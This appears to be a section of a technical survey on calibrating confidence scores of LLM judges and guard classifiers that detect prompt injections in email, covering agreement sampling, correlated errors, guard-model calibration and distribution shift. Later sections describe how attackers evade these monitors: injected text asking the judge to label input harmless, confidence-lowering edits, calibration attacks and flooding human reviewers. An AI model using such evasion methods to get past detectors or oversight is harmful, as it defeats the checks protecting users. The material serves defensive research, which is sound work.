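*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) is the largest study. Its 53 participants, from a graduate computer science course, drew 50 answers per question from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at a temperature of 1, or 265,000 answers in total. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level, four-option multiple-choice questions, and from AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers.

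Agreement was higher on questions where the majority answer was right, but the relationship was weak, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59 across models and question sets. The GPQA results show how this affects a gate that accepts any answer with at least 80% agreement.

| Model | Majority answers wrong, all questions | Share of questions with at least 80% agreement | Majority answers wrong among those |
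|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| gpt-4.1-mini, written reasoning | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| gpt-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

For gpt-4.1, the largest model, the gate would accept 77% of the answers and lower the error rate only from 52% to 48%. The gate works best for gpt-4.1-mini with written reasoning, where the error rate falls by a third. This fits the idea that sampling is more informative when it averages over different reasoning traces. However, Ding found that reasoning improved the correlation only slightly, and the participants wrote their own prompts.

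The 48% figure probably won't hold for newer models or for email. In a smaller check on 48 GPQA questions with ten answers each, high-agreement answers were wrong 36% of the time for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. How often answers are wrong despite agreement evidently depends on the model, so a developer has to measure it on labeled attacks.

Other confidence scores weren't clearly better than agreement between repeated answers. On 50 GPQA questions with gpt-4.1-mini, the correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for the mean of ten verbalized confidences and 0.19 for P(True), but the sample was too small to rank them. Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. In a simulation, stopping once the answers had converged used 60% fewer samples without raising the error rate.

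Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, distinguishes a score's ability to rank answers from its ability to improve them. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, carried out household tasks in a text game. At each step, a checking program reworded the prompt three times and replaced the model's action if too few of the new answers matched it. Agreement predicted task success with an AUROC of 0.990. But in a run of 90 attempts, checking used 4.32 times as many model calls and didn't change any outcomes.

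This result is less discouraging for a confidence gate, which needs only the ranking to send doubtful emails to a person, than for a system that keeps asking the judge until it settles on a verdict. But the ranking can also leave most answers tied. In Sethi's test on 60 arithmetic problems with a larger model, three extra samples disagreed with the original answer on only two problems. The reported AUROC of 0.750 implies that both of those answers were wrong and that the model's other two errors had full agreement.

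The closest test of voting by a judge is *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), where the judge looked for mistakes instead of attacks. A 14-billion-parameter model read records of a customer service agent's work, 100 of them correct and 300 with one planted mistake, such as a refund without an eligibility check. A single run caught 85.7% of the mistakes with no false alarms. The majority of three runs caught 84.3% with one false alarm, using three times the compute. The single run's verbalized confidence was also better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.033 compared with 0.084 for the vote share, which can take only two values with three votes. Voting didn't fix the judge's main weakness, which was missing invented promises in the agent's replies. The single run caught 18% of these and the vote caught 16%.

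### Rewording the question or the email

Rewording a prompt can reveal errors that repeating it does not, such as a preference for one answer position. Ding reordered the options of 48 GPQA questions and found that the majority answer had the same content in every order for only 35% of the questions with gpt-4.1-mini and 56% with gpt-4.1. Some of the agreement under a fixed order therefore came from a bias toward certain letters. A judge that answers A for "attack" and B for "harmless" could have the same bias, and repeating one prompt would never reveal it. Checking for this takes one extra call, with the letters swapped and the two token probabilities averaged.

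Rewording the email itself gives a noisier signal. Ganiuly and Smaiyl (2025), in *Trustworthiness Calibration Framework for Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, replaced words with synonyms and changed punctuation, and GPT-4 kept the same verdict for 91% of emails. They used this figure to grade the model, not to score individual emails. GPT-4's accuracy was 96.6%, so if both figures describe the same emails, at most about 38% of the emails whose verdicts changed were originally misclassified. Sending every email with a changed verdict to a person would then mostly send emails that the model had classified correctly.

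Another check is to ask opposite questions. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use pairs of claims of which exactly one is true. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so the check can detect an error without knowing the right answer. A detector could similarly ask a model whether an email is an attack and, separately, whether it is harmless. But a model that mistakes an injection for ordinary mail will answer "no" and "yes", which are consistent but both wrong. Gorbett and colleagues found that the check misses many shared errors for this reason.

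### Asking a different model

A second model helps only if it catches attacks that the first one misses. With two possible verdicts, two detectors that are both wrong about an email always agree, so their agreement can't expose the error. If detectors 1 and 2 miss shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

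Suppose two models each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. That rises to 3.3% if the correlation between their misses is 0.26, and to 4.2% if it is 0.36. Gorbett and colleagues measured average correlations of 0.26 for pairs of models from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations to judge whether claims were true.

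In their data, choosing a model from another family lowered shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With a different type of classifier, shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so it seems wiser to choose a second detector by measuring what it misses than by who made it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to have more correlated errors, which limits what a developer gains by pairing two accurate models.

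Adding more models doesn't help much either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were logically related. The effective number of independent votes among k judges is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. Here φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth only 1/φ, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent errors would have made them right 99.99% of the time. Some of the shared errors may be reasonable disagreements, since the correct label was the majority view of 100 people and many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous.

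The same formula roughly estimates how much repeated runs of one judge add. Suppose a judge is wrong on 18% of inputs and changes its verdict on 5% of repeats. The correlation between the errors of two runs is then 1 − 0.05 / (2 × 0.18 × 0.82), or 0.83, and ten runs are equivalent to about 1.2 independent votes.

Repeated samples use the same model, prompt and email, and rephrasing changes only the wording of the prompt or email. Different models are usually trained on similar text, and they still classify the same email. An injection that looks like an ordinary business message can get past all of them for the same reason. An attacker may also add text meant to push every answer toward the same classification.

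Two papers on attack detection give some direct evidence of this. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested three small classifiers and a judge built on Qwen2.5-7B, and found a "unanimous blind spot" of injections that all four missed. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* combined the weighted scores of several judges on 159 generated attacks and 770 harmless prompts from Singapore's public service chatbots. Some pairs did slightly better than a single judge, but adding more models often made the results worse.

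## Does the confidence stay calibrated on new kinds of attack?

A developer has to set a detector's threshold using known attacks, before the supplier's email arrives. If the email's injection differs from those attacks, the detector may score it much lower than an equally dangerous injection of a familiar kind. This is attack shift, a difference between the attacks used to set a detector's threshold and those it has to score later. The developer can fix the problem by moving the threshold if the detector still ranks attacks above ordinary mail, but no threshold will work if new attacks score no higher than ordinary mail.

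### Guard models and jailbreaks

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is the first systematic study of calibration in guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Liu and colleagues tested nine models on 12 public datasets, measuring confidence by the probabilities of the two label tokens, normalized to sum to 1. Their ECE, like Delaunay's, compares certainty with accuracy.

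Calibration was uneven even on ordinary inputs. Among the six models that could screen prompts, average ECE over seven datasets ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the original Llama Guard. WildGuard's ECE was 4.4% on one dataset and 33.8% on another. The models were mostly overconfident, and Llama Guard and WildGuard made most of their predictions with more than 90% certainty.

The most useful comparison for seeing the effect of jailbreaks is between two sets of prompts from the HarmBench benchmark, one of plain harmful requests and one of jailbreak prompts. The comparison is rough because the two sets don't contain the same requests.

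| Guard model | ECE, plain harmful requests | ECE, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 68.1% | 69.3% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 30.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8.8% | 46.2% |
| Aegis Guard Defensive | 50.5% | 40.4% |
| Aegis Guard Permissive | 59.4% | 54.4% |
| WildGuard | 6.3% | 34.9% |

The three models with the lowest ECE on plain requests were much worse calibrated on jailbreaks, so good calibration on familiar inputs did not predict good calibration on jailbreaks. The other three were already so badly calibrated that jailbreaks made little difference or helped. WildGuard's classifications held up better than its probabilities, with an F1 score of 92.8% on the jailbreak prompts.

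Liu and colleagues also tried three corrections that don't require retraining. Contextual calibration measures a model's probabilities on a blank input and divides them out, so it needs no labeled data. It worked best on ordinary prompts for four of the six models. Temperature scaling, which makes every probability more or less extreme, worked best on responses for six of the nine. Batch calibration, which adjusts for the average prediction over a set of unlabeled inputs, raised the average ECE on prompts for all six models. None of the three came close to fixing the jailbreak results. Contextual calibration lowered the six-model average ECE from 50.8% to 43.9%, and temperature scaling only to 49.1%.

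Newer guard models are better calibrated on average. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) report an average ECE of 0.138 for Qwen3Guard and 0.088 for their own LLaDA-Guard on safety benchmarks that they kept out of training. LLaDA-Guard compares how probable the text is under the labels "safe" and "unsafe" instead of predicting a verdict token, so every word contributes to the score. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.043 for a guard without reasoning. But these averages over safety benchmarks don't show how a threshold performs when the attacks change.

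### One threshold, several kinds of attack

Biswas tested this in *Confidently Wrong* by setting each detector's threshold as a developer might. He chose the threshold that flagged 1% of 399 harmless prompts from a standard dataset of direct injections, then used it unchanged on everything else.

The indirect attacks were instructions placed at the end of emails and tables from the BIPIA benchmark. Some inserted scams or misinformation. Others, which he calls hijacks, contained nothing harmful but changed the form of the assistant's answer, for example by having it translate or encode the text. The detectors were three small classifiers and a judge, Qwen2.5-7B, which he scored by comparing its probabilities for the tokens "Yes" and "No".

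| | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2 86M | Prompt Guard 2 22M | Qwen judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections missed | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% | 31.2% |
| Jailbreaks missed | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% | 8.1% |
| Scams and misinformation missed | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% | 46.7% |
| Hijacks missed | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% | 80.5% |
| Harmless documents flagged | 39.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| Harmless prompts with attack-like words flagged | 46.0% | 19.2% | 13.0% | 2.9% |

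Miss rates range from 1% to 97%, and they don't simply rise with distance from the original data. All four detectors did better on jailbreaks than on the direct injections that came with the harmless prompts, probably because jailbreaks resemble the detectors' training data. All four did worst on hijacks, and a developer who checked the threshold only on jailbreaks would have had no warning of this.

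The false positive rate also changed. A threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless inputs flagged 40% of harmless documents with ProtectAI v2 and 0.1% with the judge. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) describes the same problem for jailbreak detectors, since curated harmless prompts can differ a lot from what real chatbot users write. The best threshold can vary even when the data stays the same. *PIDS-Bench* reports training the same classifier five times with different random seeds, and the best threshold on the validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904.

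### How sure the detectors were when they missed

Biswas measures the confidence of misses with a number he calls severity. If M is the set of missed attacks and p is the attack score, then

severity = (1/|M|) Σ (1 − p), summed over the attacks in M.

A severity of 0.99 means that the detector gave the attacks it missed an average probability of 99% of being harmless. Severity was between 0.990 and 0.999 for every combination of the three classifiers and four kinds of attack with at least ten misses. The judge's severity was 1.000 on all four kinds, so the attacks it missed had an average score below 0.0005.

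The low thresholds make these numbers look more striking than they are. A missed attack scores below the threshold t, so severity can't fall below 1 − t. The threshold for the larger Prompt Guard 2 was 0.004, which guarantees a severity of at least 0.996. Biswas points this out and adds that the missed attacks had average scores of roughly 0.001 to 0.007, generally well below the thresholds. Lan and colleagues provide better evidence because they used a cutoff of 0.5, where severity could have been as low as 0.5. The same classifier's average confidence on the attacks it missed was still 98.9%.

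Severity was as high on direct injections as on indirect ones. New attacks changed how often the detectors missed but hardly changed their confidence when they did. Similarly, the smaller Prompt Guard 2 model missed far more attacks than the larger one, with about the same confidence. A confidence gate would therefore have sent almost none of the missed attacks to review.

Biswas ran the indirect injections on two small Qwen models with no other defense, and 41% worked on one model and 43% on the other. Attacks that the detectors missed worked about as often as those they caught. In a further test on 91 injections, an automatic rewriting program raised the miss rate of the larger Prompt Guard 2 from 59% to 99%, but the rewritten attacks worked only 15% of the time, compared with 38% for the originals.

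The two larger classifiers seem to miss indirect attacks for different reasons. ProtectAI v2 gave harmless-sounding instructions an average score of 0.523 on their own and 0.070 inside a document. Meaningless padding of the same length didn't lower the score, so the ordinary text around the instruction caused the drop. Prompt Guard 2 scored these instructions near zero either way and reacted mainly to harmful content. Neither tendency would help detect the attack in the supplier's email, where a routine business message surrounds a request to forward a document.

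### A judge with a good ranking and a bad threshold

The judge's result on hijacks is the clearest case of a threshold that doesn't carry over. Its AUROC was 0.909, so it usually scored a hijack above a harmless document, yet it missed 80.5% of hijacks. It flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents, a tenth of what the developer was willing to accept, so the threshold was far too strict. Biswas concludes that the scores still separate the two groups and that only the threshold was wrong.

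The classifiers had a worse problem, which was that their scores separated hijacks from harmless documents poorly, with AUROCs of 0.42, 0.62 and 0.58. Resetting the threshold on the harmless documents themselves, the best a developer could do, gave miss rates of 99%, 96% and 100%. These are higher than before because the old thresholds flagged more than 1% of harmless documents.

It is less clear that a new threshold would let the judge catch the hijacks it missed. Biswas doesn't report the judge's miss rate at a new threshold, and a judge can have a respectable AUROC but very low recall at a 1% false-positive rate, as OpenAI's default jailbreak judge did. Liu, whose study of agents' tool outputs is separate from the guard-model study by Liu and colleagues, built a judge on the same Qwen model and set its threshold on BIPIA's own harmless inputs. That judge caught 14.9% of BIPIA's injections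 overall and 1% of those that change how the assistant answers, the group that includes the hijacks. Liu's prompt asked about unwanted actions, so it may have been a poor fit for these attacks. Even so, a developer shouldn't expect a new threshold to catch most of the missed hijacks.

Liu's other results show that the ranking itself depends heavily on the type of attack. PIGuard caught 95% of the injections in BIPIA but 2% of those in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks, with the threshold set separately for each benchmark. Its training data included more than a thousand BIPIA inputs. The training data also included most of the attack instructions from a third benchmark, but as short prompts. When those instructions appeared inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52% of them, compared with 56% of the instructions that were not in its training data. A detector may therefore miss an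 attack whose wording it was trained on if the attack appears in an unfamiliar kind of document.

Biswas also ran a small test in which each of about 210 malicious inputs included a short added message asking the judge to label the input harmless.

| Detector | Mean attack score before and after | Attacks missed before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen judge | 0.049 → 0.017 | 70.8% → 80.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 0.029 → 0.353 | 55.7% → 4.3% |
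| ProtectAI v2 | 0.176 → 0.666 | 68.1% → 18.6% |

The message helped attacks get past the judge but made them easier for the classifiers to detect. The classifiers don't follow instructions, and they classified the added text as an injection. The effect on the judge was modest. With the message, it missed 31 attacks it had previously caught and caught 10 it had previously missed. The test used only one message and one 7-billion-parameter model, so it shows that such text can change a token probability, but not how large the change would be in a stronger judge.

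### Why ECE can hide confident misses

A standard calibration test can give a good grade to a detector that misses attacks with near-certainty. With N inputs, attack scores p and labels y (1 for an attack, 0 for a harmless input), the pooled ECE is

ECE = (1/N) Σ_b |Σ (p − y)|,

where the inner sum runs over the inputs in bin b. Suppose m of the inputs are confidently missed attacks. Each has a p near 0 and a y of 1, so it changes its bin's inner sum by at most 1. Together, the m misses can add at most m/N to the ECE. If a detector misses ten attacks in a stream of 10,000 emails, those misses add at most 0.001, however sure the detector was. Adding more harmless mail shrinks the limit further, while severity stays the same because it only counts the missed attacks.

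The misses may even add nothing to the ECE. Like Detector B in the earlier example, a detector that gives every email the same score has an ECE of zero if that score matches the share of attacks. If the score and the share are both 0.01, the detector misses every attack, and each miss has a severity of 0.99.

Biswas found a real case in the larger Prompt Guard 2. On a set of 60 scam and misinformation attacks and 778 harmless documents, the model's pooled ECE was 0.062, which most people would consider good. Its ECE on the attacks alone was 0.907. The pooled figure stayed low because 60 attacks among 838 inputs can add at most 0.072 to the pooled ECE.

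When every label is 1, the ECE equals one minus the average score, so an ECE of 0.907 means these attacks scored 0.093 on average. A threshold of 0.5 would miss most of them, but at the frozen threshold of 0.004 the detector caught 78%, while also flagging 14.5% of the harmless documents. An ECE computed on attacks alone also penalizes justified uncertainty. An attack that deserves a score of 0.4 counts as an error of 0.6, and a detector that scored everything 1 would get a perfect result. This ECE is a useful measure of how low a detector scores attacks, but it needs to be reported with a false positive rate.

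### Three kinds of detector on 47,611 inputs

Lan and colleagues compared four detectors on the same inputs: a typed decision model (Jev), the two Prompt Guard 2 classifiers and a GPT-5.5 judge that wrote out its probability. They chose the prompts, temperatures and thresholds on separate data and froze them before the main test, which prevented them from tuning a detector to the test set. Jev answered one fixed question, and they used its probabilities without adjustment.

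| Detector | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives | Attacks missed at 0.5 | Harmless inputs flagged at 0.5 | ECE | Brier | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 judge | 0.897 | 8.4% | 17.1% | 13.0% | 0.221 | 0.163 | 0.664 |
| Jev | 0.871 | 12.5% | 64.9% | 4.8% | 0.541 | 0.440 | 1.432 |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 0.757 | 1.2% | 93.2% | 10.0% | 0.821 | 0.817 | 5.064 |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 0.714 | 0.9% | 90.8% | 14.3% | 0.801 | 0.794 | 4.625 |

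The judge's verbalized probabilities had the best AUROC and calibration, a better result than most of the question-answering studies would suggest. Jev did somewhat better at a 1% false positive rate, but neither was good enough to block mail automatically. Since each method came from a different model, the result doesn't show whether GPT-5.5's token probabilities would have beaten its written ones. No published study seems to have compared token and written probabilities from the same judge on new kinds of attack.

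Training for calibration gave Jev no clear advantage over an ordinary classifier corrected with temperature scaling. After this simple correction, the larger Prompt Guard 2 had an ECE of 0.571 and a Brier score of 0.439, both about the same as Jev's, and its log loss of 1.104 was better than Jev's. The comparison somewhat favors Prompt Guard 2, because Lan and colleagues fitted its temperature on data like the test data and made no such adjustment to Jev.

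All the calibration figures depend heavily on the proportion of attacks in the test. Attacks made up 88% of the inputs, so a detector that gave them low scores was bound to have a high ECE. Giving every input a score of 0.88 would have produced an ECE of about zero, a Brier score of 0.104 and a log loss of 0.363. This would have beaten every real detector on all three measures, even though a constant score can't distinguish attacks from other inputs. On ordinary mail, where attacks are rare, low scores would look well calibrated.

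The mix also affects the ranking figures. BIPIA supplied 86% of the attacks and PIDS-Bench supplied 97% of the harmless inputs, so AUROC mostly measures whether a detector scores attacks from one benchmark above harmless inputs from another. The 1% limit on false alarms allows only 56, and the harmless inputs that PIDS-Bench's makers designed to look like attacks could easily use those up.

Results for the separate datasets are more informative. When a dataset contains only attacks or only harmless inputs, the detector's average score can be calculated directly from its ECE. Tensor Trust contained only attacks here, and NotInject contained only harmless prompts with attack-like words. BIPIA was 99.9% attacks, so the averages calculated for it are very close approximations.

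| Average attack score | Jev | Prompt Guard 2 86M | Prompt Guard 2 86M, temperature-scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor Trust (attacks) | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| BIPIA (attacks) | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| NotInject (harmless) | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.30 |

Prompt Guard 2 gave the Tensor Trust attacks high scores, but on average it scored BIPIA's attacks lower than harmless prompts. Temperature scaling brought the averages for BIPIA's attacks and harmless prompts to about 0.3. This reduced overconfidence but didn't make the scores more useful. Jev separated the two averages somewhat, but its average of 0.34 for BIPIA's attacks is still below any usual blocking threshold. The gap between the Tensor Trust and BIPIA results helps explain why Delaunay's typed models looked so strong, since all his attacks came from Tensor Trust.

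Some of the prompts BIPIA labels as attacks may not be attacks. Biswas left out categories such as requests to recommend a book or summarize a report, reasoning that a detector is arguably right to score them low. Lan and colleagues don't report excluding any such categories, so some of the misses in their results may be disagreements about labels. Still, the owner of an email assistant might want to know about any paragraph that gives the assistant a new task, even a harmless one.

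### Escalating nearly everything

Lan and colleagues then asked what share of inputs a confidence gate must send to review for the whole system to miss at most 1% of attacks. Jev or a Prompt Guard 2 classifier made the first decision. The gate sent the least certain inputs to the GPT-5.5 judge, whose verdict was final, and the researchers increased the share until the system met the target.

| First detector | Share sent to review | Harmless inputs blocked |
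|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 91.9% | 40.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 92.5% | 43.7% |
| Jev | 92.6% | 45.8% |

Every first detector had to pass on more than 91.8% of its inputs. The researchers found these operating points using the test labels, so a developer who sets a threshold in advance might do worse. The differences between the rows are too small to mean much.

The large share of attacks among the inputs explains much of the result. At a cutoff of 0.5, the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed 39,119 attacks, and a 1% limit allows only about 420. Even if the gate escalated only missed attacks and the reviewer caught every one, the gate would have had to escalate the other 38,699, or 81% of all inputs. For Jev, which missed fewer attacks, the minimum was 56%. If only one email in a thousand were an attack, the minimum would be less than 0.1% for both.

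The actual share in such a mailbox would be far above that minimum, because a gate can't tell the missed attacks from harmless mail that looks equally uncertain, so it has to escalate all of it. The false positive rates allow a rough estimate of the share. The reviewer had flagged 98.6% of harmless inputs in its calibration data. If it did the same in the main test, it blocked nearly every harmless input it received, so at most 41% to 47% of harmless inputs can have gone to review. For a mailbox of mostly harmless messages similar to those in the test, that suggests escalating somewhat over 40% of the mail, rather than 92%. That is still far too much for a human reviewer, and too much for an assistant if most of the escalated mail ends up blocked.

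The reviewer's threshold also affects these results. The researchers had tuned it to avoid missed attacks, so the reviewer blocked nearly every harmless email sent to it. At the default cutoff of 0.5, the same reviewer flagged only 13% of harmless inputs but missed 17% of attacks, far above the 1% target. A better reviewer might meet that target while blocking much less harmless mail, but it wouldn't reduce escalation much, because escalation depends mainly on how many attacks the first detector confidently passes.

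### How fast real attacks change

These studies move a detector abruptly from one benchmark to another, but real attacks may change more gradually. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on the first month of a collection of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from 2023. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months, but it still performed far better than the detectors that faced an unfamiliar type of injection in Biswas's tests.

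Retraining the detector each week on its own labels, with no new human labels, cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. This worked because popular jailbreaks changed slowly enough that each week's detector could catch most of the next week's. This method can't be expected to work on a completely new kind of attack, because the detector would label the attack harmless and then train on that mistake.

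Conformal methods use calibration data to set a threshold with a formal guarantee that a given error rate stays below a limit, provided that new inputs resemble the calibration data. *Conf-Guard* (2026) applies this to jailbreaks that develop over several turns. When the method was calibrated on 10 of 13 attack strategies and tested on held-out ones, it was often fairly robust, but the guarantee sometimes failed, for example with Prompt Guard 2 as the underlying classifier.

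In both cases, nobody had adapted the new attacks to the detector. Piet and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker either doesn't know about the detector or doesn't try to evade it.

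## Can an attacker change the confidence a model states?

An attacker can change the confidence that at least some judges state. McCauley and Schulz (2025), in *Same Model, Different Hat*, injected text that lowered the reported confidence of OpenAI's default jailbreak judge from 95% to 67.5%, just below the default threshold of 70%. It is harder to say how often this would work, because the most detailed measurements come from question answering, and a human-checked comparison of judges covers their verdicts but not their stated confidence.

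A judge writes its confidence one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it, including the developer's instructions, the email and the judge's own verdict. The developer controls the instructions, but a stranger wrote the email, which is often the longest part. The model has no separate mechanism that shields the confidence number from the email's influence.

Text in the email can affect both the probability of a verdict token and the confidence the model writes. The written number has an extra weakness because it is ordinary output, so anything that changes what the model writes can change it. Asad and colleagues found that even benign instructions about how firmly to answer shift it. The software that receives a 0.65 can't distinguish real doubt about the email from the effect of something in the email.

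### Three aims

An attacker might want to lower the attack score of a real attack, raise the detector's confidence in a wrong verdict, or raise the attack score of harmless mail. The table shows how two common policies would treat an example of each.

| Aim | Attack score | Certainty | Block at 0.70 | Review at 0.35, block at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the score of a real attack | 0.95 → 0.65 | 0.95 → 0.65 | Blocked → delivered | Blocked → reviewed |
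| Raise certainty in a wrong verdict | 0.40 → 0.05 | 0.60 → 0.95 | Delivered either way | Reviewed → delivered |
| Raise the score of harmless mail | 0.02 → 0.50 | 0.98 → 0.50 | Delivered either way | Delivered → reviewed |

With a single threshold of 0.7, an attacker only has to lower the score of a real attack to 0.69. If the developer adds a confidence gate that sends any email with a certainty below 0.7 to a person for review, the attacker has to lower the score to 0.3, because emails scoring between 0.3 and 0.7 are reviewed. The gate therefore helps against attackers who can lower the score only partway.

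An attacker can target the gate itself by flooding its reviewers. Suppose a mailbox receives 10,000 emails a day, the gate sends 100 of them to review, and the reviewers can read 100. If someone sends 900 harmless messages that score in the review range, the queue grows to 1,000, and a real attack in it has a one in ten chance of being read that day. If the software delivers unreviewed mail, the attack can get through, but if it holds that mail, the mailbox owner doesn't receive the ordinary messages in the queue.

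There is less research on flooding than on evasion. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes attackers tampering with a shared prompt template so that a safeguard rejects safe requests from the template's users. *EchoGram*, from the AI security company HiddenLayer, warns that false alarms can erode trust in a detector. Flooding may not take much skill, since attack-like words in harmless prompts were enough to cause many false alarms in Biswas's tests.

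### Changing the confidence and leaving the label alone

The idea of attacking confidence separately from the verdict predates most of these detectors. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, January 2024) defined a calibration attack as a change to an input that alters a classifier's confidence but not its predicted label. It described four forms, which make the classifier underconfident, make it overconfident, randomize its confidence, or lower its confidence when it is right and raise it when it is wrong.

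These results come from image classifiers, not language models. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs, one classifier had an accuracy of 88%, an average confidence of 92% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.05. The underconfidence attack cut average confidence to 47% and raised the ECE to 0.54. Another attack, which treated right and wrong answers differently, raised the ECE to 0.61. Neither attack changed the accuracy, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would not have noticed them.

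This last attack can raise ECE to at most 1 − q/K, where q is the accuracy and K is the number of classes. For a detector with two verdicts that is right 90% of the time, the limit is 1 − 0.9/2 = 0.55. At that limit, every correct verdict has a confidence of 0.5 and every wrong one has a confidence of 1, so a confidence gate would send all the correct verdicts to review and pass all the mistakes.

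Lowering confidence was easier than raising it. For CIFAR-100 images on which the classifier was about 90% confident, the attack needed an average of 8.5 queries to lower the confidence by ten points and 36.5 to raise it by the same amount. If text behaves the same way, flooding reviewers with low-confidence cases would be easier than making the classifier more confident in a wrong verdict. But the comparison is loose, because these attacks made tiny changes to pixels, while someone who writes an email can put any sentence in it.

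### Small changes to a question

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, did the first broad study of how robust a model's stated confidence is to attack. They mainly tested Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 on 200 questions from each of three sets: medical exam questions, questions that invite common misconceptions, and yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning. They asked for a confidence number in four different ways and repeated some of the tests on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o.

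Programs altered each question with synonyms, typos, or swapped and deleted words, and kept edits that lowered the model's stated confidence. They rejected any edit that changed the question's meaning too much, according to a similarity score.

Stated confidence fell by only about 6 to 8 points on average, depending on the type of change, and by 4 to 7 points on the two larger models. The drop varied widely between questions. Synonym substitution lowered confidence on 29% of questions, by an average of 18.5 points on those questions.

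The answers changed much more. Substituting synonyms changed 22% of the answers that had been right and 35% of those that had been wrong. Replacing, swapping and deleting words changed 42% of the right answers and 74% of the wrong ones. Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o changed their answers less often, but still changed 13–27% of the right ones and 30–62% of the wrong ones.

For a detector, a changed verdict matters more than a few points of confidence. Suppose a judge's answer on an email changes from "attack, 95%" to "harmless, 85%". The stated confidence drops by only 10 points, but the attack score drops from 0.95 to 0.15. Averages of stated confidence would show a small effect, even though the email is now delivered instead of blocked and 85% is high enough to pass most confidence gates.

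One small test in the study is closer to attack detection because it used a task with two labels. Obadinma and Zhu took movie reviews that other researchers had altered to make models misjudge whether the review was positive. The alterations were not designed to change the model's confidence. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 100% to 86%, but its average stated confidence fell only from 92.7% to 90.4%. An attacker who can change the verdict may therefore get a wrong verdict stated with high confidence, even without targeting the confidence, because models tend to state high confidence in whatever they answer.

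The study has a gap, because it tried only to lower confidence. Obadinma and Zhu point out that the stated confidence is usually around 90% already, which leaves little room to raise it. An attack detector's score has much more room to move, since it can fall almost all the way from 1 to 0 while the written confidence stays near 90%.

### Damage and direct requests

When the researchers deleted the most important words from a question one by one, average stated confidence stayed within 15% of its starting point, even after most of the question was gone. The answers changed steadily as more words disappeared, so they reflected the question's content better than the stated confidence did.

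Direct requests had a much larger effect. In a separate test, the researchers added one of 12 phrases about how confident the model should be. Phrases in the user's question that lowered confidence did so by an average of 21 points for Llama-3-8B and 27 for GPT-3.5. Those that raised it did so by an average of about 7 points for both models, probably because stated confidence was already so high. The table shows the results of plainly requesting low confidence when the prompt asked only for an answer and a number.

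| Position of the request | Llama-3-8B, drop in points | GPT-3.5, drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's question | 61 | 63 |
| In the system prompt | 50 | 29 |

The request worked better in the user's question than in the developer's system prompt. This is a concern for judges because the text they read from strangers usually arrives in the same part of the input as a user's question. However, these were open requests from the user, which a model is supposed to follow. A judge's prompt normally presents the email as material to assess, and a well-trained judge should ignore instructions inside it. The drops of 50 to 60 points show how far the stated confidence can move when a model follows a request, but they don't measure how often a judge would follow one from an email.

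The effect also depended on how the model was asked for its confidence. Under word-level changes, GPT-3.5's average confidence on the reasoning questions fell by about 1 point when it gave a single number and by 19 points when it rated each step of its reasoning. The attacks generally lowered confidence more for methods that produced lower confidence to begin with. An attacker may also be able to move a judge's scores most in doubtful cases, which are the ones a gate exists to catch.

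### Mitigations that failed

Averaging over repeated answers didn't help. When Llama-3-8B answered the questions about misconceptions three times, with reasoning, word-level changes lowered its average confidence by 11 points, compared with 4 points for a single direct answer. Asking for a phrase such as "very certain" instead of a number gave drops of about 6 points, similar to those for numbers. Asking for the confidence in a second call, without telling the model that the answer was its own, was no clear improvement for Llama-3-8B, whose confidence dropped by 8.6 points on average. The average drop for GPT-3.5 was 2.8 points.

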